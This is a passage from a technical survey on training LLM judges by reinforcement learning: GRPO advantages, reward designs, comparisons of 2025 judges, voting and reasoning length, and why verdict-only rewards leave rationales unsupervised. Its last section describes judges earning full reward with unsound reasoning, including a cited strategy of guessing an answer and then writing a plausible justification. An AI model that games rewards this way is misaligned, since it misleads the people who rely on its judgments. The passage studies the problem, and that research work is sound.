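Here ρᵢ is the probability of judgment i under the adjusted judge, divided by its probability under the judge that wrote it. Judgments with positive advantages become more probable, and the others become less probable. The clip function limits how far one batch can move the judge. Once a right judgment has become 20 percent more probable, raising its probability further brings no gain. The limits 0.8 and 1.2 are typical but adjustable. The KL term penalizes drift from the starting model, as in RLHF.

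Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage. If a judgment reaches the right verdict but contains a false statement, the tokens in that statement still get +0.58.

When a share p of the group is right, GRPO gives each right judgment an advantage of +√((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer outcome therefore gets the larger advantage, positive or negative. If only one judgment in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. This helps on a hard pair, where one good attempt has a large effect, but it does harm on a mislabelled pair, where seven sensible judgments count as wrong and the one that matches the incorrect label gets +2.65.

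When all eight judgments in a group are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group gives no signal. This becomes a problem as training goes on. If the judge is right 95 percent of the time on a certain pair, all eight judgments will be right in about two groups out of three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), and the computation used to generate those groups is wasted.

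Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation also removes some differences between reward schemes. Rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, apart from the effect of ε. Yet Whitehouse and colleagues report that adding a penalty for wrong verdicts raised their judge's score by 2.9 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 6.3 on another. If they used the standard normalisation, and the penalty didn't also change how the program treated unreadable answers, most of this must be chance variation between runs. A difference of a point or two between published judges could then be chance too.

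### When a consistency bonus cancels out

An attempt to reduce position bias failed because of the same arithmetic. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a judge trained with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and a bonus of 1 for consistency. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a right verdict earned the bonus if most verdicts were right in each order.

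The judgments in a GRPO group all concern the same pair in the same order, so either every right judgment in the group earns the bonus or none does. Let aᵢ be 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one, with mean ā and standard deviation s. The reward is rᵢ = k·aᵢ, where k is 2 if the bonus applies and 1 if it doesn't. The mean reward is then k·ā and its standard deviation k·s, so

Aᵢ = (k·aᵢ − k·ā) / (k·s + ε) = (aᵢ − ā) / (s + ε/k)

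k cancels out, apart from its effect on the tiny ε. In the group with six right judgments, the bonus changes the rewards to 2 and 0, the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation to 0.866. A right judgment gets 0.5/0.866 ≈ +0.58, as before. The bonus raises the average reward in the logs but has practically no influence on what the judge learns.

A consistency reward can work if it differs between judgments in the same group. Whitehouse and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only when the judge was right in both orders of a pair. If the training program matches each judgment with a single judgment from the other order, two correct judgments in the same group can earn different rewards, depending on whether their matches are also correct. Normalising rewards within the group preserves that difference. On pairs with checkable answers, their 8-billion-parameter judge got 39.1 percent right in both orders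 without this reward and 43.9 percent with it. The share of verdicts that flipped when the order changed fell from 36.8 to 28.7 percent. Training on both orders without the consistency reward barely helped, as a judge trained on each pair in one random order scored 38.3 percent.

### Five judges from 2025

In 2025, five teams published judges trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. Two of the teams used no example judgments. Whitehouse and colleagues started J1 from ordinary Llama models. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) started from models that had already learned to reason at length by copying DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The reward was 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

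| Judge | Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM (Liu, Wang and colleagues) | Gemma 2 27B | Fine-tuning on filtered judgments and general instructions | About 237,000 |
| RM-R1 (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | Copying about 8,700 teacher judgments | Public pairs on chat, code and maths |
| Reward Reasoning Model (Guo and colleagues) | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B and 32B | Nothing further | About 420,000 |
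| J1 (Whitehouse and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Nothing | 22,000, all synthetic |
| Think-RM (Hong and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | Copying the teacher's longest correct judgments | About 6,000 |

Guo and colleagues labelled many of their preference pairs without human annotators. About 180,000 pairs come mostly from questions with known answers. A small model writes several solutions to each question, a program checks them, and a correct solution is paired with an incorrect one. GPT-4o labelled another 80,000 pairs.

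They also trained a second judge from the same models and data that gives its verdict without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, reasoning seems to have added little on average, with RewardBench scores of 91.2 percent with it and 90.4 without, but its effect varied widely by category. The reasoning judge was ahead on reasoning problems, by 98.3 to 90.9 percent, and behind on hard chat questions, by 81.1 to 85.1. At 7 billion parameters, it was 10.5 points ahead on reasoning problems and 4.8 behind on safety. A rationale helps most when the judge can work out an answer, and may hurt when the label depends on taste.

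RM-R1's strongest results are also on reasoning problems. Chen and colleagues report 91.8 percent in maths and 74.1 percent in code on RM-Bench, where the best earlier models had scored 73 and 63. They also added the parts of their method one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model and measured its score on RewardBench. The untrained model scored 85.8 percent. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89.5, asking the judge to classify the request and write its own rubric or solution raised it to 90.8, and training the judge to copy a teacher's judgments before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4. Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, though Chen and colleagues conclude that it is insufficient alone. Stability is a better argument for copying a teacher first. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training when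 the judge had started without examples, but rose smoothly when it had first copied a teacher.

One example compares two answers on the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, a bare list of eleven symptoms and a shorter list with explanations. The judge trained only with reinforcement learning praised the bare list as comprehensive and well organised. The judge also trained to copy teacher models gave accuracy a weight of 40 percent, objected that "vision loss" and coloured skin lesions are not typical of the disease, and chose the shorter list, which was labelled as the better answer. Its priorities were better, but one of its two objections is doubtful, because vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease. It still received the full reward because its choice matched the label.

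J1 shows that synthetic pairs can be enough to train a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues used 17,000 pairs from rewritten chat instructions and 5,000 from maths problems. Their 70-billion-parameter judge scored 69.6 percent on the whole PPE benchmark, which combines the human votes of PPE-Preference with pairs that have checkable answers. DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2 percent with about ten times as many pairs, which Whitehouse and colleagues take as evidence for the quality of their data. But the Llama model they started from already scored 65.8 percent, so about half of the gap existed before they trained it.

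A more informative comparison is with EvalPlanner, an earlier judge from Meta that learned from the same 22,000 pairs through two rounds of DPO. At 8 billion parameters, the GRPO judge scored 59.8 percent on PPE, compared with 54.1 for EvalPlanner, and 42.0 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 30.2, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. At 70 billion, the gains were 1.7 and 3.4 points, and EvalPlanner was slightly ahead on RewardBench, with 93.8 percent to 93.3. In DPO, the judge learns from texts that an earlier version of itself wrote. In GRPO, it writes new ones at every step, so training corrects its current mistakes, and this seems to matter more for a small model.

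In Think-RM, reinforcement learning served largely to shorten the long, repetitive judgments that the judge had learned to write through distillation. On RM-Bench, the judge wrote 3,229 tokens per judgment before reinforcement learning and 1,799 after it, while accuracy stayed at about 75 percent. On data like the training data, accuracy rose from 74.9 to 81.5 percent. Hong and colleagues also trained a version that predicts how strongly people prefer one response to the other, on a scale from −3 to 3 without zero. It received a reward of 1 for the exact value and 0.5 for only the right direction, so GRPO can learn from groups where every judgment picks the right response but some miss the exact value.

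DeepSeek-GRM's results depend more on the earlier stage, when it trains on filtered judgments. After that stage, reinforcement learning raised its average over several benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9 percent. When Liu, Wang and colleagues skipped the filtered judgments and first trained only on general instructions, reinforcement learning raised the average from 66.1 to 68.7 percent. A scalar model with compatible training data averaged 68.6 percent. On pairs with checkable answers, it scored 66.7 percent, compared with 59.8 percent for DeepSeek-GRM.

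### Rewards for judges that score one response

A judge that scores responses one at a time needs a different reward, because a label marking A as better than B doesn't specify A's score. If the dataset contains a reference score s*, from people or from a stronger judge, the reward can be the negative squared error, −(s − s*)². With a reference score of 7, a judge that writes 7 gets 0, one that writes 6 gets −1, and one that writes 2 gets −25. Liu, Wang and colleagues used a stricter rule for single responses, which gives 1 for the exact score and −1 for any other, so a 6 and a 2 would both get −1 in this example.

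Squared error has its own problem under GRPO. Suppose four judgments give scores of 7, 7, 6 and 2 when the correct score is 7. The rewards are 0, 0, −1 and −25, and the advantages are about +0.61, +0.61, +0.51 and −1.73. The score of 2 makes the standard deviation so large that an exact answer and a near miss are reinforced almost equally.

Reference scores are expensive, and annotators often disagree about them, so several teams have trained such judges from pairwise labels instead. Whitehouse and colleagues split each pair into two separate prompts. The judge scores each response from 0 to 10 without seeing the other, and both judgments get a reward of 1 if the preferred response has the higher score. This is simple, but each judgment's reward depends on the other score, so a sensible 8 for the good response gets no reward if the judge gave the bad one a 9.

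Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *PaTaRM*, give each judgment its own reward. The judge scores both responses several times, and the program compares each score with the average score of the other response. If m⁺ and m⁻ are the average scores of the preferred and the rejected response, then

reward for a score s of the preferred response = f(s − m⁻) if s > m⁻, otherwise 0

reward for a score s of the rejected response = f(m⁺ − s) if s < m⁺, otherwise 0

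The function f is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one. Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 9, 7, 7 and 5, averaging 7, and the rejected one gets 6, 6, 5 and 7, averaging 6. The 9 is 3 points above the rejected response's average, so it gets a reward of 1.4. Each 7 gets 1.2, and the 5 gets nothing. For the rejected response, the 6, 6 and 5 get 1.2 each, and the 7 gets nothing because it is not below the preferred response's average. Since each score is compared with an average, one stray score no longer spoils the reward for the rest.

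When Jian and colleagues replaced the two levels of f with a constant 1.3, the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter judge collapsed late in training. They think that because even a tiny margin then earned the full reward, training didn't push the judge to score good and bad responses clearly apart, so small random changes in its scores could reverse their order.

The method raised Qwen3-8B from 78.1 to 84.3 percent on RewardBench and from 71.0 to 78.7 on RM-Bench. A scalar model trained from Qwen3-8B on the same pairs scored higher on RewardBench (86.3) but lower on RM-Bench (70.3), slightly below the untrained model. The pattern was the same at 14 billion parameters. This agrees with the early finding that scalar models fit familiar data well but generalize less well than judges to unfamiliar data.

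Jian and colleagues also flipped some of the labels at random. With 10 to 20 percent flipped, the judge's best score was higher than with clean labels, while the scalar model's declined. With half flipped, the scalar model fell to chance, while the judge's score dropped and then partly recovered. Labels that are wrong half the time contain no information about which response is better, so whatever the judge recovered must have come from its earlier fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the method preserves existing skill under bad labels, but not that it can learn from them.

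### Using unlabelled data

Unlabelled pairs are much easier to collect than labelled ones, since any model can write two answers to a prompt. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) first trained a judge on a large amount of unlabelled data and then fine-tuned it on labelled preferences. It generalised better than several baselines. This approach does not teach the judge to reason, so *GRAM-R²* (2025), from Northeastern University in Shenyang, adds self-training, in which a model learns from training targets it produces itself for unlabelled examples. The resulting judge writes a rationale with each preference, and it beat several strong scalar and generative models at ranking responses and in RLHF.

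Self-training makes sense when a subject has few labels but many unlabelled responses. However, nothing outside the model corrects its wrong labels. If the judge already prefers long answers, it will label them as better and learn the preference again.

### Comparing the methods in one setting

Most of these results come from different models, datasets and benchmarks, but Raychev and colleagues compared three of the methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B. The model had to pick the better of two short stories from Reddit. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which had been trained on readers' votes and agreed with them on 79 percent of held-out pairs.

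| Training | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR | 60.7% |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The gap is probably this large partly because of the task. A judge can't tell from a story how Reddit readers voted on it, so it has to learn their taste from the labels. STaR trains the judge only on judgments it could already make. Distillation trains it on the judgments of a larger model that apparently had not learned this taste either. Of the three methods, only GRPO pushes the judge directly towards the labels, both on the pairs it gets wrong and on those it gets right. Distillation should do relatively well in maths, where a strong teacher model judges more accurately than the model it trains. Raychev and colleagues did not test DPO on judgments here, and they present the comparison as support for choosing GRPO, not as an exhaustive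 test.

The extra accuracy requires generating a lot of text. Each training step used 16 prompts with eight judgments each. In a separate run, the judge reached 64.5 percent accuracy after 100 steps, or 12,800 judgments, which is about the same as distillation's final accuracy. It needed 300 steps, or 38,400 judgments, to reach 82.3 percent. However, higher agreement with the preference labels didn't always make the judge a better source of rewards for training another model.

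Distillation takes the fewest resources to start with if a good teacher is available. It needs one usable judgment per pair and a single run of supervised training, and a few thousand examples can be enough. The judge is unlikely to become much better than its teacher, and a small judge may copy the teacher's style without learning to judge as well. STaR needs no teacher, but there is little reason to use it alone when DPO can learn from the wrong judgments that STaR discards. DPO suits developers who have labels but no teacher, and who want to generate the judgments in one or two large batches instead of throughout training.

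GRPO has the best results in direct comparisons with the alternatives, and it needs only labels. However, it takes the most computation, and the starting model has to get some verdicts right, or there is nothing to reinforce. A short stage of copying helps with this and makes the training more stable. Developers whose starting model already reasons at length can probably skip that stage, as Guo and colleagues did.

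## Spending more computation on each judgment

Developers can make a trained judge's verdicts more accurate by having it write more about the responses it is judging. They can sample several judgments and combine the verdicts, or let the judge reason longer in a single judgment. Samples can run in parallel, so with enough hardware they add little delay, while longer reasoning makes every verdict slower.

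### What voting can gain

Suppose a judge picks the right response 70 percent of the time, and its errors are independent from one judgment to the next. A majority of five judgments is right when at least three of them are:

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five judgments at 70 percent therefore give a majority that is right 83.7 percent of the time, and fifteen give 95.0 percent.

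Samples from a real judge don't behave like this, because some pairs are harder for it than others. Suppose it is right 80 percent of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40 percent of the time on the rest, where a bias towards long answers misleads it. Its overall accuracy is still 70 percent. A majority of five is right on 94.2 percent of the easier pairs and 31.7 percent of the harder ones, or 78.6 percent overall. With fifteen votes, overall accuracy rises to 80.0 percent. With many more it falls back towards 75, because voting removes the judge's random errors but not its biases, so the majority becomes almost always right on the easier pairs and almost always wrong on the harder ones.

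*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that position bias, a preference for the first response, could skew the majority even over repeated trials. Shuffling the responses before each sample largely cancels this bias, but a preference for length or a confident tone has no equally simple fix.

Using different models as voters helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families vote on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

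k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.44, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2.0 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 1/0.44 ≈ 2.3. The panel was right on 92.7 percent of the pairs, where independent voters of the same quality would have reached 99.5. The best single judge scored 95.5 percent, although one needs labels to know which judge that is. On a separate test of language inference, where the models decide whether one sentence follows from another, the panel was wrong on 9.1 percent of the items on which all nine agreed.

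Repeated samples from one judge probably share even more errors than different judges do, since they come from the same weights. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a judge agreed with itself 86 percent of the time at a high sampling temperature, while different judges agreed with each other 76 percent of the time.

### Voting in practice

Early results on voting were encouraging. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues averaged their verifier's probability of "Yes" over up to 32 rationales. On grade-school maths, averaging two rationales was enough to beat greedy decoding at all three model sizes they tried. In greedy decoding, the model writes a single rationale by taking the most probable token at every step. The average can also show doubt that a single rationale would hide. In one example, a solution to an algebra problem simplifies an expression to (3/2)x − 23/2 when the answer is (3/2)x − 13. A scalar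 model gave the solution a score of 0.827, while the verifier's average was 0.438. The verifier's rationales evidently reached different verdicts, but on average they slightly favoured the correct one.

DeepSeek-GRM scores each response from 1 to 10, and Liu, Wang and colleagues add up the scores from several judgments. This reduces noise and breaks ties. Two responses that both get a 7 in one judgment may have totals of 29 and 28 after four. The judge writes new criteria each time, so the total also covers somewhat different aspects of the responses.

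They also trained a filter, a scalar model that estimates whether a judgment is correct. Only the judgments it rates highest count towards the total. The table gives the average score over several benchmarks.

| Judgments sampled | All vote | Only the filter's choices vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Most of the gain comes from the first eight judgments. The first few votes mainly make up for the randomness that sampling adds. A single judgment with greedy decoding, which avoids that randomness, already scores 69.9, and 32 judgments scored only 1.1 points higher.

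The filter helped more. Using only its top-rated judgment out of 32 scored 71.5, higher than a vote of all 32. But its training labels record only whether a judgment's scores matched the preference data, so it learned to recognise judgments that tend to reach the right verdict, whether or not their reasoning is good. It may also work partly as a second reward model that evaluates the responses itself. On pairs with checkable answers, where scalar models had done better than DeepSeek-GRM, the filter raised the score of the 32-judgment vote from 60.4 to 63.2.

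Later judges show similarly modest gains. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, 16 votes raised the RewardBench score from 82.2 to 84.8 percent for the 7-billion-parameter judge and from 91.2 to 91.9 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one. In 2026, Raychev and colleagues tried 5 and 16 votes with their creative-writing judges and found only "modest further gains". They decided the gains weren't worth the computation and used a single judgment for each order of the responses when training policies.

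### Tournaments among many candidates

To find the best of many responses, a pairwise judge can also spend computation on more comparisons. Guo and colleagues tested two ways of organising these comparisons for their Reward Reasoning Model. In a knockout tournament, the judge compares responses in random pairs and the winners advance, so n responses need n − 1 comparisons. In a round robin, the judge compares every response with every other, and the Elo system used in chess turns the wins and losses into ratings.

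In a knockout, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best response. With eight responses, the best one has to win three rounds. If it wins each comparison 90 percent of the time, it wins all three with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Losing it matters less if another correct response wins instead, which is common in maths, where several responses may have the right answer.

Guo and colleagues compared the two methods by having the judge choose among eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter judge, with the number of judgments each method needs if the round robin covers every pair.

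| Method | Judgments per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 90.0% |
| Round robin | 28 | 90.3% |
| Knockout, eight votes per pair | 56 | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight votes per pair | 224 | 90.5% |

Making 32 times as many judgments raised the score by half a percentage point. There was probably little left to gain, since no judge can pick a correct solution when all eight are wrong. Voting helped more on a harder task, choosing among 32 answers to questions in maths, science and general knowledge. Five votes per comparison raised the same judge's average from 77.4 to 79.7 percent, but the smaller judge's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.2 to 49.0. A knockout seems the sensible default for picking a single winner. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every response, so a round robin or a sample of its matches suits it better.

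### Longer reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how a judge's agreement with their reference judge changes with the length of its reasoning. They had the reference judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each set of judgments. Agreement is on the scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Effort | Reasoning tokens per judgment | Agreement |
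|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Going from low to medium effort added 3.9 points of agreement per 100 extra tokens, and going from medium to high added 0.4. High effort may still be worth using, because policies trained with the high-effort judge were also better on average. The three judges were trained separately, so the results don't show how a single judge would change if it could use more tokens.

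Guo and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by cutting off judges' reasoning at different points. Longer limits gave higher accuracy on RewardBench for judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. However, a judge that has learned to reason at length may be cut off before it reaches its main point, so the test probably understates how accurate a judge trained to reason briefly would be.

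In several results from 2026, longer reasoning brought little or no benefit. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting, which used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and at high effort, which used about 10,400. Its pass-or-fail verdicts matched the reference grades on 84 percent of proofs at both settings, while the cost of grading 200 proofs rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the changes cancelled out. For GPT-OSS-120B, more effort raised agreement with the reference grades from 72 to 84 percent. The effect of extra effort on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, even on the same task.

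Reasoning also can't supply evidence that the judge has failed to find. *PlaylistEval* (2026) tested judges on very long videos, where the main difficulty is locating the relevant moment. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 51.7 percent with minimal reasoning to 59.2 percent with a little. Nearly doubling the output from there raised accuracy only to 59.7 percent.

How much reasoning helps also depends on the kind of question. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran small Qwen3 models as judges with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where the judge has to check steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the cases they examined, reasoning did harm when it led the judge to weigh irrelevant considerations. The Reward Reasoning Model fits this pattern, since it was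 less accurate on hard chat questions than a judge trained to answer at once.

The evidence on creative writing is mixed. Raychev and colleagues cite an earlier study, LitBench, which found that reasoning before the verdict could make judges less accurate at predicting which stories readers preferred. In their own experiments, trained judges that reasoned were more accurate than trained answer-only judges at every size. But the reasoning judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge that has learned readers' taste from labels could well make better use of reasoning than one that has to guess what readers like.

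Reasoning can even make a majority vote less accurate. When Kohli prompted the nine models to reason step by step on the language-inference test, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. The reasoning may have led the models to the same wrong answers.

### Covering more criteria or checking one in depth

Two rationales of the same length can use their tokens very differently. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes breadth (covering more criteria) from depth (checking the substance of a response more thoroughly). The paper's judge, Mix-GRM, learns to use breadth for matters of preference and depth for questions with a correct answer.

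To make the training examples, they broke a model's rationales into units that each contained a criterion, an assessment and a small verdict. For a broad rationale, they merged the units from two independent samples and removed duplicates. For a deep one, a model first solved the task, then used its solution to reassess at most three criteria. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 9,000 examples and then trained it on verdicts with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained separate judges on ordinary rationales, only broad rationales and only deep rationales. The table shows average accuracy on pairs of each kind.

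| Rationales in training | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Broad only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Deep only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, breadth helps on preference and hurts on correctness, while depth does the reverse. After reinforcement learning, the deep judge has caught up with the broad one on preference, but the broad judge is still more than six points behind on correctness. The deep judge's advantage doesn't come from length, because it writes the least, at 702 tokens per judgment against 731 for the mixed judge and 824 for the broad one. Reinforcement learning also made the mixed judge better at choosing between the two styles, although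 the reward depended only on the verdict. The share of its rationales with the intended structure for the type of question rose from 73 to 95 percent.

Two examples show how each style fails. In the first, a user asks in Japanese whether Afghanistan is a puppet of Pakistan, and one response is detailed but in English while the other is in Japanese. The broad judge includes language among its criteria and picks the Japanese response. The deep judge concentrates on the historical content and picks the English one. The second is a chemistry question about which of several reactions is most likely to occur. The broad judge favors a wrong response because that response discusses every option, while the deep judge works out the reaction itself and chooses the correct response.

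Using more criteria isn't always better, either. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues pooled the criteria from four rationales, keeping the ten most frequent worked better than keeping them all. Selecting criteria by frequency is effectively a vote, and it has the same limit as a vote on verdicts, since a criterion that the model consistently omits won't be in the pool.

### Deciding where to spend

These results vary so much by model and task that developers need to measure the gain on their own data. They can run the judge at two or three levels of effort on a few hundred labelled pairs, and divide the change in accuracy by the extra tokens. Measuring each kind of request separately is best, because an average can hide a gain in maths and a loss in chat. If the results differ a lot, a small routing model can select which requests the judge should reason about. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained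 one to maximise the number of correct verdicts within a fixed budget, including when the mix of requests differs from the training mix.

To predict whether voting will help, a developer can measure how often the judge is right on each pair. Suppose the developer samples eight judgments per pair. If nearly every pair has either zero or eight correct verdicts, voting will change almost nothing. It helps when many pairs have five to seven correct, and hurts when many have one to three. Measuring only how often the judge agrees with itself is not enough, because a judge can be consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two small, older judges. Llama 3 8B repeated its scores more consistently than Qwen2.5 7B (97.3 versus 92.3 percent) but matched human ratings less well.

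Majority voting should be compared with a single greedy judgment, because comparing it with a single random sample makes voting look better than it is. Voting also counts only the verdicts and ignores the reasoning behind them. If three of five judgments favor the same response, it wins even if one favors it for being concise, another for being thorough, and the third for citing a source that doesn't exist.

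## Why verdict labels leave the reasoning unsupervised

A judge trained only on verdicts can receive the full reward even when its reasoning is bad. This often happens in pairwise comparisons, because bad reasoning can easily lead to the right verdict.

### The rationale drops out of the reward

Let x stand for the prompt together with both responses, and v* for the labelled verdict. The judge writes a rationale c and then a verdict v, and earns 1 if v = v* and 0 otherwise. Its average reward on this pair is

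E[1(v = v*)] = Σ_c π(c | x) · π(v* | x, c) = π(v* | x)

The sum runs over every rationale the judge could write, multiplying the probability of each by the chance that the right verdict follows. The total is the probability of the right verdict. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation and points out that two judges with the same probability of the right verdict can therefore receive the same reward while writing very different rationales.

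Suppose one judge checks the facts in both responses and another praises whichever response is longer. If each picks the labelled response on 70 percent of pairs, each receives an average reward of 0.70. A rationale affects the reward only by changing how often the judge picks the labelled response. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, describes a low-effort strategy that such rewards permit, in which the model guesses or recalls the answer and then writes a plausible justification for it.

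GRPO compares judgments within a group, but this adds no information about the reasons behind them. If all eight judgments in a group reach the right verdict, they receive the same reward and give no training signal, even if one cites a decisive factual error and the other seven cite good formatting.

### Guessing pays when there are two answers

A correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning, because a comparison has only two possible answers and a judge that reasons badly can still be right about half the time.

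Suppose 40 percent of a judge's rationales are sound and always lead to the right verdict, while the other 60 percent are unsound and lead to the right verdict half the time. The judge is right with probability 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. If training rewards every correct verdict, then 0.30 / 0.70, or about 43 percent, of the rewarded judgments have unsound rationales.

Now suppose the task is a maths problem with a numerical answer, where unsound reasoning reaches the right answer only 1 percent of the time. The model is right on 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.406 of its attempts, and 0.006/0.406, or 1.5 percent, of the rewarded attempts contain unsound reasoning. The model reasons equally badly in both cases. If unsound reasoning instead led to a random guess among four answer options, the share would be 27 percent.

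*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* notes that people who prepare maths problems for reinforcement learning often avoid this by removing multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, or by rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer itself. Pairwise judging can't be changed in this way, because the task is to choose between two responses.

### Every sentence gets the same credit

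GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage, so it reinforces a false sentence when the verdict is right and discourages it when the verdict is wrong. Whether training makes the sentence more likely overall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose six of eight judgments are right, and each right one gets +0.58 while each wrong one gets −1.73. If a false sentence appears in three of the right judgments and one of the wrong ones, its total is 3 × 0.58 − 1.73 ≈ 0, and training leaves it about as common as before. If it appears in four right judgments and one wrong one, the total is +0.58 and it becomes more common. So training can fail to remove a false statement that doesn't affect the verdict, and can even make it more common if it happens to accompany right verdicts.

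The same applies to the judge's choice of criteria, which may be the most important part of a rationale on subjective tasks. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed a model the human annotator's reason for each preference in 102 judgments and measured how much its predictions changed at each token. The passages that name and define criteria made up 16.7 percent of the tokens but 44.4 percent of the total change. In one judgment of a story-writing task, the model had given "Originality" a probability of 0.83 as a criterion. After seeing the annotator's reason, which concerned factually verifiable details, the model shifted towards words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

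Verdict-only training doesn't credit those few tokens separately. If a judge picks the wrong criterion but applies it carefully, it may reach a wrong verdict, and training then makes both the bad choice and the careful work less likely.

### A direct comparison of maths and judging

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a paper from Alibaba, tested the argument by giving models two kinds of task. The first was solving the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each solution with a reference solution and assessed both the answer and the reasoning. The second was judging pairs of responses from the HelpSteer3 validation set. A program checked each verdict against the label, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored how closely the model's critique matched the annotators' critiques.

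Right answers with invalid reasoning were common in judging, though extremely rare for every model in maths. The main result is the share of right verdicts that came with a flawed critique, shown in the third column below. The last column combines the two before it to estimate how often a judgment with a flawed critique was still right. This estimate assumes that every wrong verdict had a flawed critique, which the researchers found to be almost always true.

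| Judge | Verdict accuracy | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Flawed critiques with a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | 58% |
| RM-R1 7B | 65.0% | 44.2% | 45% |

The estimates in the last column are all close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because a critique that argues for the wrong response can hardly match human reasons for preferring the other one. The method therefore counts nearly every wrong verdict as flawed, however careful the critique was.

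"Flawed" here also means that a critique didn't resemble what annotators wrote, whereas in the maths test it meant that a solution was invalid. For the training reward, the researchers accept a critique only if it scores above 0.5 against the human one on F1, which penalises both missing and extra reasons. The measurement presumably uses the same cut-off. Suppose the annotators gave two main reasons and the judge gives three, one of which matches. Because a third of the judge's reasons match and they cover half of the annotators' reasons, the F1 is 0.4. The critique fails even if its other two reasons are true and relevant. Some of the difference between maths and judging must therefore come from the stricter test.

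The researchers checked their method against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores agreed with the labels on 45. The agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small, and Gemini was also one of the judges in the comparison.

A different way of measuring gives quite different rates. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro combine the annotators' reviews into one reference explanation and then check whether each judge's rationale covered its key points. By this measure, 12.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts on HelpSteer3 had an unsound rationale, less than half the Alibaba figure. For the 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, the rate was 59.0 percent. The exact rates therefore mean little on their own, but under both methods some judges often reach right verdicts with poor reasons.

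### Why labels for reasons are scarce

The obvious remedy is to label the reasons as well, but the Alibaba researchers describe human critiques as difficult and expensive to collect. Of the roughly 164,000 preference pairs they assembled from 13 sources, only the 36,000 from HelpSteer3 included them. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is more optimistic about new data. Asking annotators for reasons makes them compare the responses more carefully, so a project that wants good preference labels may collect reasons anyway, and would then only need to list them as separate points. This doesn't help with the large existing datasets that lack reasons.

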